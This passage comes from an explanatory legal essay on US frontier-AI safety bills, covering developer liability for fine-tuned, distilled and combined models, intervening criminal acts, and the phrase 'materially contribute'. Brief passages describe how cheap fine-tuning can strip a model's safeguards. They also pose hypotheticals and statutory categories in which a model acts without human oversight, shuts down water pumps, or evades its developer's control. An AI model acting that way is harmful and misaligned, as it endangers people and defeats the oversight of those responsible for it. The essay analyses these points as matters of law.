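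If the bill had become law, a developer facing a large penalty would have raised the literal reading, and courts are reluctant to rewrite a statute to make someone liable. But courts also try to avoid readings that defeat a law's purpose, and the state would have had other arguments. A cheaply fine-tuned copy might be a covered model, since its weights are mostly the product of the original training run. The copy would also nearly always run with other software, and a model combined with other software is a separate kind of derivative with no cost condition. Even if both of these arguments failed, the original model could have materially enabled the harm by serving as the copy's starting point.

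The developer would have had to test for cheap modifications in any case, because its protocol had to describe how testing assessed the risks of "post-training modifications". The bill defined these to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, regardless of cost.

### How little fine-tuning it takes

In June 2024, the Assembly committee raised a more basic doubt about the thresholds, which rewording the cost phrase would not have resolved. It noted that the original developer would be responsible for its model through any fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third of the original computing power. The committee wrote, "It is not clear that this is possible."

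The committee took its figures from leaked specifications and from OpenAI. The leaked specifications, which the committee warned might not be entirely reliable, put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. OpenAI said that its models' behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. At roughly 2,048 tokens each, 100 examples come to about 200,000 tokens, or about 1.5 parts in 100 million of the reported original training data.

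If each token takes as much computing in fine-tuning as in the original training, 30 percent of GPT-4's training would be 3.9 trillion tokens. The original developer would then have been responsible for fine-tuning runs almost 20 million times as large as one that could change the model's behavior.

The comparison doesn't show that 200,000 tokens can make a safe model dangerous. OpenAI's figure was guidance for customers who wanted to adjust a model, perhaps to make it answer in a particular style. Training a model to stop refusing questions it can already answer is probably a small change of that sort, while teaching it chemistry it never learned should take much more training. The committee said only that it might become clearer how much fine-tuning it takes to make a safe model unsafe.

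Under the proposal, the planned Frontier Model Division would have updated the computing thresholds from 2027, but it is hard to see what number it could have chosen. A threshold low enough to match the committee's figures would have shifted nearly all responsibility for modified models from the original developer to students, small companies and the attackers themselves, and a group planning a massacre would not comply with a duty to publish a safety protocol. A high threshold would have left the duties with a company able to carry them out, but made it answerable for changes it had no part in.

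The August amendments set a permanent $10 million floor, so no later regulation could have made a fine-tuner with a modest budget responsible for a modified model. The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" doesn't remove the committee's doubt, but a developer can take reasonable care over a range of modifications that it could never guarantee to be safe.

### An agent built from several models

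SB 1047 treated a copy of a covered model combined with other software as a derivative. On its own, that rule would have covered too much. If a company used a covered model only to write the help messages in a large product, the whole product could count as a derivative, and harm from any part of it could count as harm caused by a derivative.

An exclusion in SB 1047 dealt with this problem. When a covered model worked together with other programs or models, the resulting harm did not count unless the covered model had materially contributed to their ability to cause it. As Zvi puts it, being part of a larger piece of software was not enough. The later laws have a shorter version of this exclusion. For example, the text of SB 315 that the Illinois Senate passed excludes harm caused by a frontier model in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm".

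Suppose an agent combines a frontier model that reads messages and makes plans, a small specialist model that predicts chemical reactions, and ordinary programs that place orders and control equipment. A group uses the agent in an attack, and the frontier model's developer relies on the exclusion.

| What the frontier model did | SB 1047 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Turned the specialist model's results into tidy reports | Excluded | Excluded |
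| Chose the specialist model's tasks and corrected its mistakes | Probably not excluded | Probably not excluded |
| Carried out one half of the attack while other software separately carried out the other | Excluded, if read literally | Not excluded |
| Wrote the specialist software months earlier but took no part in the attack | Probably not excluded | Unclear |

The reports are the easy case, because the group could have read the results without them. Correcting the specialist model's mistakes is very different, because a model that predicts reactions may be of little use to people who can't tell which predictions to trust. A frontier model that identifies the reliable predictions makes the specialist model more dangerous than it was alone.

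The two wordings can give different results when the frontier model and the other software contribute separately to the harm. Suppose the model, without supervision, shuts down a city's water pumps while a separate program blocks the emergency phone lines, and many people die who would have survived either failure alone. The model did not improve the program's ability to block phone lines, so under SB 1047's wording the developer could argue that the exclusion applies, even though the model shut down the pumps. A court would probably have resisted this argument, since the clause was plainly aimed at models with a minor role. SB 315 avoids the problem because it refers to the model's contribution to the harm.

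SB 1047's wording fits software that a model wrote before an attack well, since the model contributed to what the software can do. Under SB 315, however, the incident must involve a frontier model "doing" one of the listed things, and a model that nobody was running at the time of the attack may not have done any of them. The harm may still qualify if writing the software counts as expert-level assistance with the weapon.

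The exclusion may not add much to SB 315. Under the bill, a risk is catastrophic only if the developer's activities will "materially contribute" to the harm, so harm to which the model made no material contribution would usually be excluded already. The exclusion's main use is probably to clarify that each model in a combination has to be judged on its own contribution. That contribution could be hard to establish if an agent switches automatically between several companies' models to save money, because each company would have records of only part of the work.

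### Distillation, later training and substantial modification

Developers can also build on an existing model through *distillation*, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers so that it learns to do much the same things. Since the new model is not a copy, it would not have been a derivative under SB 1047. A developer could therefore have distilled a covered model into a cheap one with similar capabilities and had no duties under the bill for the cheap one.

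According to the text archived by AGORA, New York's original RAISE Act counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. Its definition of distillation covered any supervised training on a larger model or its output that gave a smaller model similar or equivalent capabilities.

The act counted only the computing cost of the final training run toward the $5 million floor, so a developer could probably leave out what it had spent generating the larger model's answers and might stay below the floor as a result. The clause also did not cover a model distilled from a distilled model, because the larger model had to be a frontier model on the basis of its own size and cost.

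The act's duties also applied only to "large developers", meaning those that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on training such models. A start-up that distilled a rival's model for $6 million would have produced a frontier model without becoming a large developer. The clause therefore mainly affected big companies that released smaller versions of their own models.

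The original RAISE Act set no threshold for fine-tuning by outsiders. It required a large developer's protocol to describe tests of whether people could misuse or modify the model, combine it with other software or use it to create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk. If someone modified the model and caused a disaster, the developer's responsibility depended on the causal link and on the act's conditions for harm by an intervening actor.

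SB 315's threshold of 10^26 operations counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A company that trains a model with 8×10^25 operations and then uses 5×10^25 on reinforcement learning has a frontier model, because the total is 1.3×10^26. The company could not avoid the law by describing the second stage as a separate project.

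The rule is less clear when two companies train the same model. Suppose one company releases an open-weight model trained with 9×10^25 operations and a second fine-tunes it with another 2×10^25. The total passes the threshold, but neither company's share does. SB 1047 would not have covered the resulting model, because its rule on fine-tuning applied only to models that were already covered. Under SB 315, the second company could be a frontier developer if "the original training run" includes a run by somebody else. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets" the threshold, which suggests that the company must have used that much itself.

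Under the broader reading, anyone who spent $100 fine-tuning an open model already above the threshold would be training a frontier model, and so might be a frontier developer that has to publish a transparency report. The heavier duties, such as the safety framework and the audits, apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Even so, this odd result would give a court good reason to prefer the narrower reading.

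SB 315 sets no point at which the original developer's responsibility ends. If someone else fine-tunes a copy of a frontier model, the copy would probably still be a frontier model, since its training includes the original run. Whether harm from the copy counts then depends on whether the original company's development or deployment materially contributed to it. This avoids arbitrary thresholds but gives developers less certainty than a rule that ends their responsibility after a stated amount of fine-tuning.

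The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would create product liability for AI systems in general, covering ordinary injuries as well as catastrophes. Its test, which uses no measure of size, is whether a "deployer" (someone who uses or operates the system) has made a *substantial modification*. This is a deliberate change that alters the product's purpose, function, design or intended use, and that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated when the product left its control. Changes that only reduce risk don't count.

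A deployer that makes a substantial modification becomes liable as if it were the developer. The original developer escapes strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness) only for harm caused solely by the modification. A claimant could still sue the original developer for careless design or inadequate warnings, and the bill lets courts hold both parties liable where both contributed to the harm.

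This test handles small changes with large effects better than a computing threshold does. A $500 fine-tune that turns a customer-service model into a weapons adviser could be a substantial modification, although SB 1047 would not have treated the person who made it as a developer. The test suits open-weight models less well. A company that publishes weights knows that people will fine-tune them and that some will try to remove the safeguards. If the company reasonably anticipated such a change, the change is not a substantial modification, and the company cannot use it as a defense against strict liability. The deployer may still be liable for intentional misuse.

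### The open-weight objection

A company that offers a model only through its own servers can filter questions, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it loses all of these controls if it publishes the weights. Critics of SB 1047 therefore objected to holding developers responsible for derivatives. The California Chamber of Commerce, quoted in the Assembly committee's June analysis, complained that developers could be liable for later uses "over which they have no control". It wanted liability to rest with the user who intended the harm. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* predicted that a duty to prevent later modifications would make large open-source models hard to develop or use in California.

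Legislators addressed the part of the objection that concerned the shutdown requirement. From June, the requirement covered only derivatives that the developer controlled. The committee told the open-source community that the models it downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch". Zvi regarded the change as a special favor to open-weight developers, since being impossible to recall may make a model more dangerous.

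Supporters relied on the causal link and the standard of care to explain when a developer would be responsible for what others did with its model. Zvi argued that a developer would be liable for harm done with a fine-tuned version of its model only if its own failure to take reasonable care had caused or materially enabled the harm, and not if the attacker could have caused it by other means. That is a fair account of the penalties if "materially enabled" is read as a but-for test. It is less convincing as an account of the ban on release, which depended on whether the risk was unreasonable and did not mention care. If no available safeguard could survive fine-tuning, a careful developer of a sufficiently dangerous model might have had no lawful way to publish its weights.

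Zvi accepted that conclusion. He argued that if a developer cannot take reasonable care with a particular release, it has a real safety problem that it should solve before releasing the model. In an earlier post, he added that if any fine-tuning ended a developer's responsibility, open-weight developers would never be responsible for anything, because they could add safeguards that were trivial to remove and blame whoever removed them.

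Both sides therefore described the same effect but disagreed about whether it was a fault. The Chamber's strongest point is that an open-weight developer can't block misuse. Its claim that the developer can't foresee misuse is weaker, because a company can find out what its model does without safeguards, even if nobody can predict who will remove them.

OpenAI did this before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Eric Wallace and colleagues report fine-tuning the model to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. The modified model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It may have slightly exceeded what other open-weight models could do in biology. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the finding is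 weak evidence about today's open-weight models. But it shows that a developer can estimate the worst case in advance, which is roughly what SB 1047's testing duty required.

Developers can also make safeguards harder to remove. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data, so that their models never learned it. The models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such material, over ten times better than models with safeguards added after training.

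That is 1,500 times the committee's figure of 200,000 tokens, but far below SB 1047's threshold of 3×10^25 operations. The largest models in the experiment had 6.9 billion parameters. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, fine-tuning one of them on 300 million tokens takes about 10^19 operations, less than a millionth of the threshold. The result therefore supports the idea that developers can protect open weights against an attacker with a small budget, but the experiment did not test most of the range for which the original developer would have been responsible.

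The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool, a weakness that fine-tuning tests alone would not reveal. A group could therefore connect a filtered model to a collection of scientific papers without changing its weights. Under SB 1047, the combination would have been a derivative, and the developer could have used the combined-software exclusion only if the model had not materially contributed to what the combination could do. If the model explained the papers and worked out why the group's attempts were failing, the exclusion would probably not have applied, although the filtering would have been good evidence that the developer had taken reasonable care.

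## Harm carried out by another person

In most cases of misuse, someone other than the developer harms the victims through a deliberate crime, and negligence law often excuses a party whose earlier carelessness contributed to such a crime. A clause in the original RAISE Act addressed this problem by setting three conditions for attributing another person's attack to a developer.

Courts already face this question in smaller cases. By September 2026, people had filed more than 30 lawsuits against OpenAI and other AI companies over suicides, mass shootings and other harm involving chatbot users, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). One concerns a shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. Prosecutors there say ChatGPT advised the accused gunman on where and when to find the most potential victims, Fortune (2026) reports. The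 widow of one victim says OpenAI knew such an attack would eventually happen. OpenAI says ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources and did not encourage a crime.

A complaint in one of the lawsuits over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, alleges that OpenAI's automated system flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence months before the attack (Michigan Public, 2026). It also alleges that a safety team urged managers to notify the authorities, but that the managers only deactivated the account and the shooter opened another.

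The Florida widow relies on what OpenAI knew about its users in general, and the Canadian families on what it knew about one user. The frontier bills do not include shootings among their pathways to catastrophic harm, but both kinds of knowledge would matter after a nerve-agent attack. According to Courthouse News, a federal judge has let a suit over a murder-suicide continue, but he ruled on its overlap with state proceedings, not on causation.

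### When a crime breaks the chain

Chief Judge Cooke wrote in *Kush v. City of Buffalo* (1983) that, under New York law, an intentional or criminal act by someone else "will generally sever the liability" of the person who was careless first. The exception is a crime that was reasonably foreseeable, and the court applied that exception in *Kush*.

Two fifteen-year-olds had summer jobs at a Buffalo high school. While the adult staff were on a coffee break, the boys went into an unlocked chemistry laboratory, took magnesium powder and potassium nitrate, and dropped bags of the chemicals out of a window to collect later. An eight-year-old found the bags, thought the chemicals were sand, and played with them and some matches. The chemicals exploded and burned his hands, arms and face.

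The school board argued that the theft relieved it of liability. The court disagreed because the board had a duty to keep unsupervised children away from the chemicals, and any injury caused by breaching that duty would involve a child taking them. A defendant cannot escape liability by citing the act it was supposed to guard against. The school's own safety regulations also hurt the board's case because they required locked rooms and a locked, fireproof cabinet.

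An older decision quoted in *Kingsland v. Erie County Agricultural Society* reached the opposite result. Boys had stolen blasting caps from an open chest, but the owner had packed the caps in tins and hidden the tins in wooden boxes. The court accepted that a theft was possible but did not think the owner should have foreseen it. Under the modern test, stated in the New York case *Hain v Jamison*, a jury usually decides whether the intervening act was "a normal or foreseeable consequence" of the situation that the defendant's negligence created.

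A developer facing a claim over a terrorist attack would probably cite a different case first. In 1993, terrorists killed six people with a bomb under the World Trade Center. The building's owner sued the companies that had allegedly made the fertilizer in the bomb. The owner said that a process patented in 1968 could have made one of the ingredients, ammonium nitrate, impossible to detonate at little extra cost. Anyone could use the process for free from 1985. Bombers had used fertilizer before, in the United States and abroad, and several European countries had restricted its sale or composition.

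Judge Roth (1999), in *PA of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp. et al*, assumed all of this was true and still upheld the dismissal. Under either state's law, the manufacturers had no duty to prevent the bombing, and it was not a "natural or probable consequence" of any defect in their products. Even given the earlier bombings, such an attack was only "a remote or theoretical possibility".

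The two decisions are compatible, but they make it hard to predict the outcome of a case involving an AI model. The fertilizer was harmless until the terrorists mixed it with other chemicals, whereas a model that answers a group's questions about nerve agents gives help that is already dangerous. Roth also left any expansion of the manufacturers' duties under New Jersey law to the legislature. Once a legislature requires developers to guard against misuse, a court could reason, as in the school case, that the duty exists to prevent that misuse.

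The result may also change with time. Judge Hoeveler, who agreed with Roth, added that the decision rested on a "slender and temporal reed", because experience with such attacks could create new duties for manufacturers.

### The three conditions in the original RAISE Act

The clause was in the New York State Senate's B print, the version that the legislature passed. A harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor" would not count as the result of a developer's activities unless:

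- those activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm;
- the actor's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities; and
- better design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated that conduct.

The state needed all three. The clause did not apply to a model that committed a crime by itself, and the developer's use, storage or release of the model still had to have "caused or materially enabled" the harm.

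The *substantial factor* requirement replaced the A print's test of whether the developer had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". A developer could therefore no longer win just because a rival's model would have helped as much. The new wording also excluded but-for causes too remote or trivial to count. For example, if a model drafted the letter that persuaded a landlord to rent a workshop to the nerve-agent group, few judges would call the model a substantial factor in the attack.

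The other two conditions are harder to apply. Sixty victims would not have met the original act's casualty threshold of 100, so suppose the railway attack had killed or seriously injured 120 people and a model had supplied the missing step.

| How the group got the help | Probable consequence of the developer's activities? | Preventable by a listed measure? |
|---|---|---|
| From a commercial model, over several weeks | Disputed | Probably, by monitoring accounts |
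| From a commercial model, after the company had flagged the group's account | Probably | Yes |
| From an open-weight model, after removing its safeguards | Disputed | Doubtful |
| From well-guarded weights that a foreign agency stole | Probably not | Probably not |

### How likely is "probable"?

In everyday speech, something is probable if it is more likely than not. On that reading, the clause would have excluded most of the catastrophes the act was meant to address, because they are foreseeable but unlikely.

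Suppose a model has a billion users, and each year one in ten million of them tries to get help with a chemical weapon. That is 100 attempts a year. If one attempt in a thousand ends in a mass attack, the cumulative chance of at least one attack is about 10 percent after the first year and doesn't pass 50 percent until almost the end of the seventh. Most regulators would consider a 10 percent annual chance of a mass attack intolerable, but for years the developer could say that an attack was not probable.

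Much depends on how broadly the court describes the "conduct" that the developer had to foresee. With these figures, it is practically certain that somebody will try to misuse the model, unlikely that anybody will succeed this year, and extremely unlikely that a particular group will release nerve agent in a particular station. New York courts do not generally require a defendant to foresee exactly how an injury happens, which favors a broad description. But the clause concerned the conduct of a person who had inflicted the harm, so a developer could argue that foreseeing a failed attempt was not enough.

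There is a good argument for a looser reading of "probable". The trial judge in the school case told the jury to find for the board if a reasonable person would not have foreseen the theft "as a probable consequence" of the board's negligence. The jury found against the board, and Cooke took the verdict to mean that the theft was reasonably foreseeable. Nothing in the opinion suggests that anyone had to show a theft was more likely than not. Legislators who use a phrase from jury instructions can be taken to know how courts apply it. New Jersey Courts' standard jury charge is looser still, because it covers an intervening act that one might anticipate as "not entirely improbable".

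The definition's structure also supports this reading. One of its two pathways was the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and people will carry out nearly all such attacks. If "probable" meant more likely than not, that pathway would almost never apply.

Developers could reply that the clause already required the conduct to be "reasonably foreseeable", so "as a probable consequence" must add a further requirement. The fertilizer decision also cites a New York case in which an injury was possible but not probable, and the defendant won. The looser reading seems more likely to be right, but the state could still lose under it, since the judges in the fertilizer case found an attack unforeseeable despite a long history of similar attacks.

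Evidence of foreseeability would often come from the industry itself. Under the New Jersey rule that Roth applied, foreseeability depended on what manufacturers could reasonably have anticipated from the industry's general experience, not on one company's private knowledge. The original act required every large developer to describe how it tested for misuse, so there would eventually have been plenty of general experience to cite. However, a company that looks hard for dangers also creates evidence against itself. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and that the government or independent experts therefore need to check their work before harm occurs. The act reduced this problem by requiring developers to test their models and keep the results, although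 it did not require an outside audit.

### The missing option of not releasing a model

The clause listed "alternative design, or security measures, or safety protocols" as ways a developer might have prevented or mitigated the attacker's conduct, but it did not list keeping the model off the market.

This makes little difference for a model on a company's own servers, because a court can ask whether a better filter or closing an account would reasonably have stopped the group. It matters more for open-weight models. If cheap fine-tuning can remove every known safeguard, the developer could argue that no design, security measure or protocol would have helped, and that the attack was therefore not a critical harm. On that reading, a developer that could have built stronger safeguards would be in a worse legal position than one whose model nobody knew how to make safe.

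A court would have had several ways around this result:

- **Safety protocols** could include a rule against publishing the weights of a model that fails certain tests. The act defined a "safety and security protocol" broadly, as including procedures that would reduce the risk of critical harm, and deciding not to release a model is a procedure of that kind. The clause used the shorter phrase "safety protocols", but a court might well have given it a similar meaning.
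- **Security measures** could include keeping the weights on the company's servers. The developer would answer that security means protecting weights from theft, and that nobody steals what a company gives away.
- **Alternative design** could include filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which O'Brien and colleagues found much harder to undo than safeguards added later. This argument is only as good as the filtering methods available at the time.

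Because of the word "mitigated", the state would also have needed to show only that a measure would reasonably have limited what the group did, not that it would have stopped the group altogether. The state's best argument comes from the rest of the act, which banned the deployment of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Legislators therefore plainly regarded withholding a model as a way to prevent such harm, and it would be odd for them to ignore that option in the same act when nothing else could work.

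### Applying the clause before release

The conditions are in the past tense and concern whether an attacker's conduct "was" foreseeable and "could have been" prevented. A court can decide this once it knows who the attacker was and what happened. But the clause was part of the definition of critical harm, so the ban on deployment required developers to apply it in advance.

Suppose a developer estimates a 10 percent chance that releasing its model would lead to an attack with 120 victims. If "probable" means more likely than not, the attack would not be foreseeable as a probable consequence of the release, so it would not be a critical harm even if it happened. The developer could conclude that the release created no risk of critical harm from that attack, and the ban would not apply. The ban would start to apply only when the chance passed 50 percent, and a risk that high would be clearly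 unreasonable.

The preventability condition causes a similar problem. If a reasonable safeguard would stop the attack, the developer can add it and release the model. If there is no such safeguard, the attack would not count as a critical harm under a literal reading, so the developer can release the model anyway. For misuse by people, the ban would then stop only developers that had left out an available safeguard, and a separate provision already required them to "implement appropriate safeguards".

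Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law, described the opposite rule in the Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze?*, writing that the act prohibited release altogether if safeguards could not prevent an unreasonable risk. Legislators probably wanted this rule, and it is how the ban reads by itself. A court could have reached the same result by using the three conditions only to assign responsibility for an actual attack, and by reading the ban to cover the risk of mass death through the listed pathways. That reading is difficult because the act gave "critical harm" one meaning for all its provisions.

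Timing would also have affected developers differently depending on how they released their models, because courts generally judge foreseeability by what the defendant could have known when it acted. A company that serves a model from its own computers is still acting each day it does so, and a flagged account can make an attack foreseeable long after release. Publishing weights is a single act, so a warning that arrives a month later is little evidence of what the company should have foreseen when it published them.

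The definition would also have complicated reporting. Developers had 72 hours to report a known critical harm and had to explain why it qualified. To report the railway attack as a critical harm, the company would in effect have had to state that the attack was foreseeable and could reasonably have been prevented. Few company lawyers would want to make that admission so soon after the attack. The company might still have had to report the attack as malicious or unauthorized use that showed an increased risk of critical harm, but it would then have had to decide whether future attacks would be foreseeable and reasonably preventable.

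### Blaming others and the burden of proof

Critics thought the act was far too hard on developers. Alliance for the Future's *The Wrong Fix* claimed that if somebody misused a model released in good faith, the developer "would have to prove they were not responsible". It compared the act to holding Ford responsible when a criminal drives one of its trucks to the scene of a crime.

The text does not support the claim about the burden of proof. Only the attorney general could sue under the act, and a party that sues normally has to prove its case. No provision reversed that rule. The clause on intervening actors reinforced it, because harm by another person did not count against the developer "unless" all three conditions held. The A print's clause worked the same way, but with a single condition.

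The truck comparison fails for similar reasons. A truck that takes a robber to a bank is hardly a substantial factor in the robbery, the robbery is not a probable consequence of selling trucks, and no reasonable design would prevent it. The crime is also nothing like the catastrophes that the act covered. The critics have a better argument with fertilizer, which is a closer comparison. New York courts have sometimes refused to hold manufacturers liable for tampering even when it was foreseeable. Roth describes a case in which someone had removed a machine's safety guards, and the manufacturer was not liable "however foreseeable that modification may have been". The original RAISE Act was stricter than the state's law on defective products in this respect, because the foreseeable removal of a model's safeguards could count against its developer.

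Under another provision, nothing was to prevent a large developer from "asserting that another person, entity, or factor may ..." for the alleged harm. This let developers make the argument without requiring them to prove it or ensuring that it would succeed. The B print began the provision with "Nothing in this subdivision", although the subdivision contained nothing else, so legislators presumably meant the whole article.

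Ebers objected more carefully that the act put every duty on developers and none on the people who fine-tune, deploy or use their models, and that developers cannot measure speculative misuse before release. The first objection is broadly accurate, but the second is too strong, because OpenAI ran worst-case tests of gpt-oss before releasing it. According to the National Law Review, opponents also said that the bill targeted models instead of the people who misuse them. But courts have long accepted that when one person commits a theft, another can also be at fault for leaving the door unlocked.

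In a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, Mackenzie Arnold warns that under existing law, courts may treat a malicious user's act as breaking the chain of causation, which would leave victims to seek compensation from attackers with little money. Arnold therefore recommends strict liability for developers in cases such as attacks on critical infrastructure. The original RAISE Act would not have solved this problem, because it gave victims no right to sue. It only let the state seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

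### What the amendment kept

The New York State Senate's 2026 amendment removed the three-part clause, and the new definition of catastrophic risk has no conditions for intervening actors. The original act was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it. She signed the amendment eight days after that date, so a court is unlikely ever to interpret the clause.

The provision on blaming others survived, and it now begins "Nothing in this article", which corrects the drafting error. It matters less than before, because the violations that now carry penalties, such as making a misleading statement or breaking the developer's own framework, do not depend on who caused an attack. If a company ignores its own rule on suspicious accounts, it has broken the law whether or not anyone is hurt, and blaming a terrorist is no defense. Blaming someone else could still affect whether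 an attack had to be reported, because the developer must report harm from a catastrophic risk only if its own activities contributed enough to the harm.

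## "Materially contribute" in the California, New York and Illinois laws

In 2026, New York's legislators replaced the three conditions for intervening actors with California's definition of catastrophic risk, and Illinois then used the same text in SB 315. The definition links the developer to the harm with the words "materially contribute", which none of the three laws defines.

No court has interpreted "materially contribute" in these laws. Only SB 53 is in force so far, and only California's attorney general can seek penalties under it. The first ruling may instead come from an employment dispute. In the text archived by AGORA, SB 53 protects employees who report a danger "resulting from a catastrophic risk" and lets them sue over retaliation. A judge in such a case might have to decide whether the employee had reasonable cause to think the definition of catastrophic risk applied.

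### One definition in three laws

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a company's handling of a frontier model, meaning its "development, storage, use, or deployment", will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from "a single incident involving a frontier model doing" one of these things:

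- providing expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the final text of SB 315 from the Illinois General Assembly differ here only in punctuation and how they write numbers. All three count intangible property but not a loss in the value of equity, so money that a model steals from bank accounts would count toward the $1 billion, but a fall in the bank's share price would not.

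The laws differ in the surrounding provisions. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. California's whistleblower chapter repeats the definition but replaces "frontier model" with "foundation model", so it protects an employee of a frontier developer who reports a danger from one of the company's smaller models. SB 1047 was meant to do the same, but its definition of critical harm still required a covered model. Illinois's whistleblower provisions use the ordinary definition, and New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

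Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard. A ruling on the definition in one state would not bind courts in the other two, but those courts would probably take it seriously because the words are the same.

### Two uses of "material"

A risk is *foreseeable* if a sensible developer could have anticipated it. The original RAISE Act required harm from attacks by other people to be a "probable consequence", but this definition does not, so an attack with a 1 percent chance of happening can be foreseeable. Developers would also struggle to argue that misuse in general is unforeseeable, because the California Legislature's findings in SB 53 list "malicious uses and malfunctions" as sources of catastrophic risk and include biological attacks among their examples.

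The risk must also be *material*, but the laws do not define how large a risk must be to count as material. One possible approach comes from US securities law. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court weighed an uncertain event's probability against its magnitude in assessing whether it was material to investors. On that approach, a one-in-ten-million chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people would matter as much as a one-in-sixty chance of an attack that kills sixty, since each amounts to one expected death. A court could instead decide that a one-in-ten-million chance is too remote to be material, however many people the pandemic would kill.

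The second "material" describes the developer's part in the harm. A model that only corrects the spelling in a group's messages makes no material contribution, even if the group is almost certain to attack. Another model might give decisive help to any group that got past its safeguards, but those safeguards might be so good that the risk is negligible.

The definition also concerns the risk that the developer *will contribute* to a catastrophe, which is smaller than the risk of the catastrophe itself. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that somebody attacks a railway station with nerve agent this year, and a 1 percent chance that somebody does so with material help from a particular company's model. Only the 1 percent counts toward that company's risk under the definition.

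The table applies each condition to the railway attack and its sixty victims.

| Condition | The railway attack | A change that would probably defeat the condition |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's activities | The company deployed the model | The group used only a rival's model |
| Foreseeable | Companies already test for help with chemical weapons | Nobody could have anticipated this kind of misuse |
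| Material risk | The model answered such questions for weeks | Strong safeguards had made such help extremely unlikely |
| Material contribution | The group got past a step that had defeated it | The model only tidied the group's notes |
| More than 50 people | Sixty | Ten of the sixty had minor injuries, which leaves exactly 50 |
| Single incident | One release in one station | Five releases in different weeks, with twelve victims each |
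| Listed conduct | Expert-level help with a chemical weapon | The model only helped to rent a workshop |
| No exclusion | The model diagnosed the group's own mistake | A textbook gave the same answer |

### What "expert-level assistance" adds

For weapons, the model's help has to be "expert-level" as well as material. Gluck calls this a relatively high standard. The standard is also ambiguous, because "expert-level" could describe either the answer or its effect on the person who receives it.

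If "expert-level" describes the answer, the standard is what a specialist would have said. An explanation that any chemistry undergraduate could give would not qualify, even if it was exactly what the group needed. If it describes the effect, help is expert-level when it lets people without much training do what normally takes an expert. A long series of simple explanations might then qualify, even if no single one was at a specialist's level. The first reading fits the wording better because "expert-level" comes directly before "assistance", but the second fits the purpose better because legislators were presumably worried about what attackers would be able to do.

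Neither reading requires the model to provide a complete method. The definition covers assistance "in" the creation or release of a weapon, so expert help with one step can be enough. Because it includes release, it also covers help with spreading the agent through a building, which may require an engineer's knowledge more than a chemist's.

A model's help can meet the test for expert-level help without meeting the test for material contribution, or the reverse. If a model gives the group an expert-level answer that the group's chemist had already worked out, the answer may contribute nothing. If an AI agent spends a month finding suppliers, comparing prices and arranging deliveries, the attack may depend on its work, but most of that work requires no expertise. The definition would exclude that attack unless the agent also gave expert-level help or evaded somebody's control.

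The first reading will probably exclude fewer cases as models improve. When a model's answers are usually as good as a specialist's, almost any technical answer it gives about a weapon is expert-level, so more will depend on whether the help was material. The agent example will not change in the same way, because booking a delivery is not expert work, however capable the model.

### How SB 53's drafts reached the phrase

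SB 53 already contained the phrase "materially contribute" when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the bill in July 2025. That draft required the harm to involve a "dangerous capability", defined in a separate list. According to the committee's later analysis, legislators had merged the list into the definition of catastrophic risk by September and had narrowed the bill in several other ways.

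| Part of the definition | July 2025 draft | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Causal link | "Materially contribute" | "Materially contribute" |
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Event | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Weapons | Expert-level assistance | Expert-level assistance |
| Cyberattacks | Conducting one or assisting in one | Conducting one with no meaningful human oversight |
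| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight |
| Models | Any foundation model of a large developer | Frontier models |
| Exclusions | None | Public information, federal activity, combined software |

The causal link stayed the same, but most of the definition around it became narrower. The July draft would have covered a hacker who used a model's advice to attack a power grid, because assisting in a cyberattack was a dangerous capability. It would also have covered ten connected attacks with twelve victims each, as a single scheme. The enacted text probably covers neither. Arson alone no longer counts either. If a model acting alone started a fire that destroyed $2 billion of forest and houses but hurt nobody, the July draft would have counted its conduct as a serious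 felony. The enacted law would count it only if the model had evaded somebody's control or if its conduct was also a cyberattack or another listed crime.

Lowering the casualty threshold was the only change that broadened the definition, and it is why the railway attack meets the enacted definition but would not have met the July one.

### Contribution without a but-for cause

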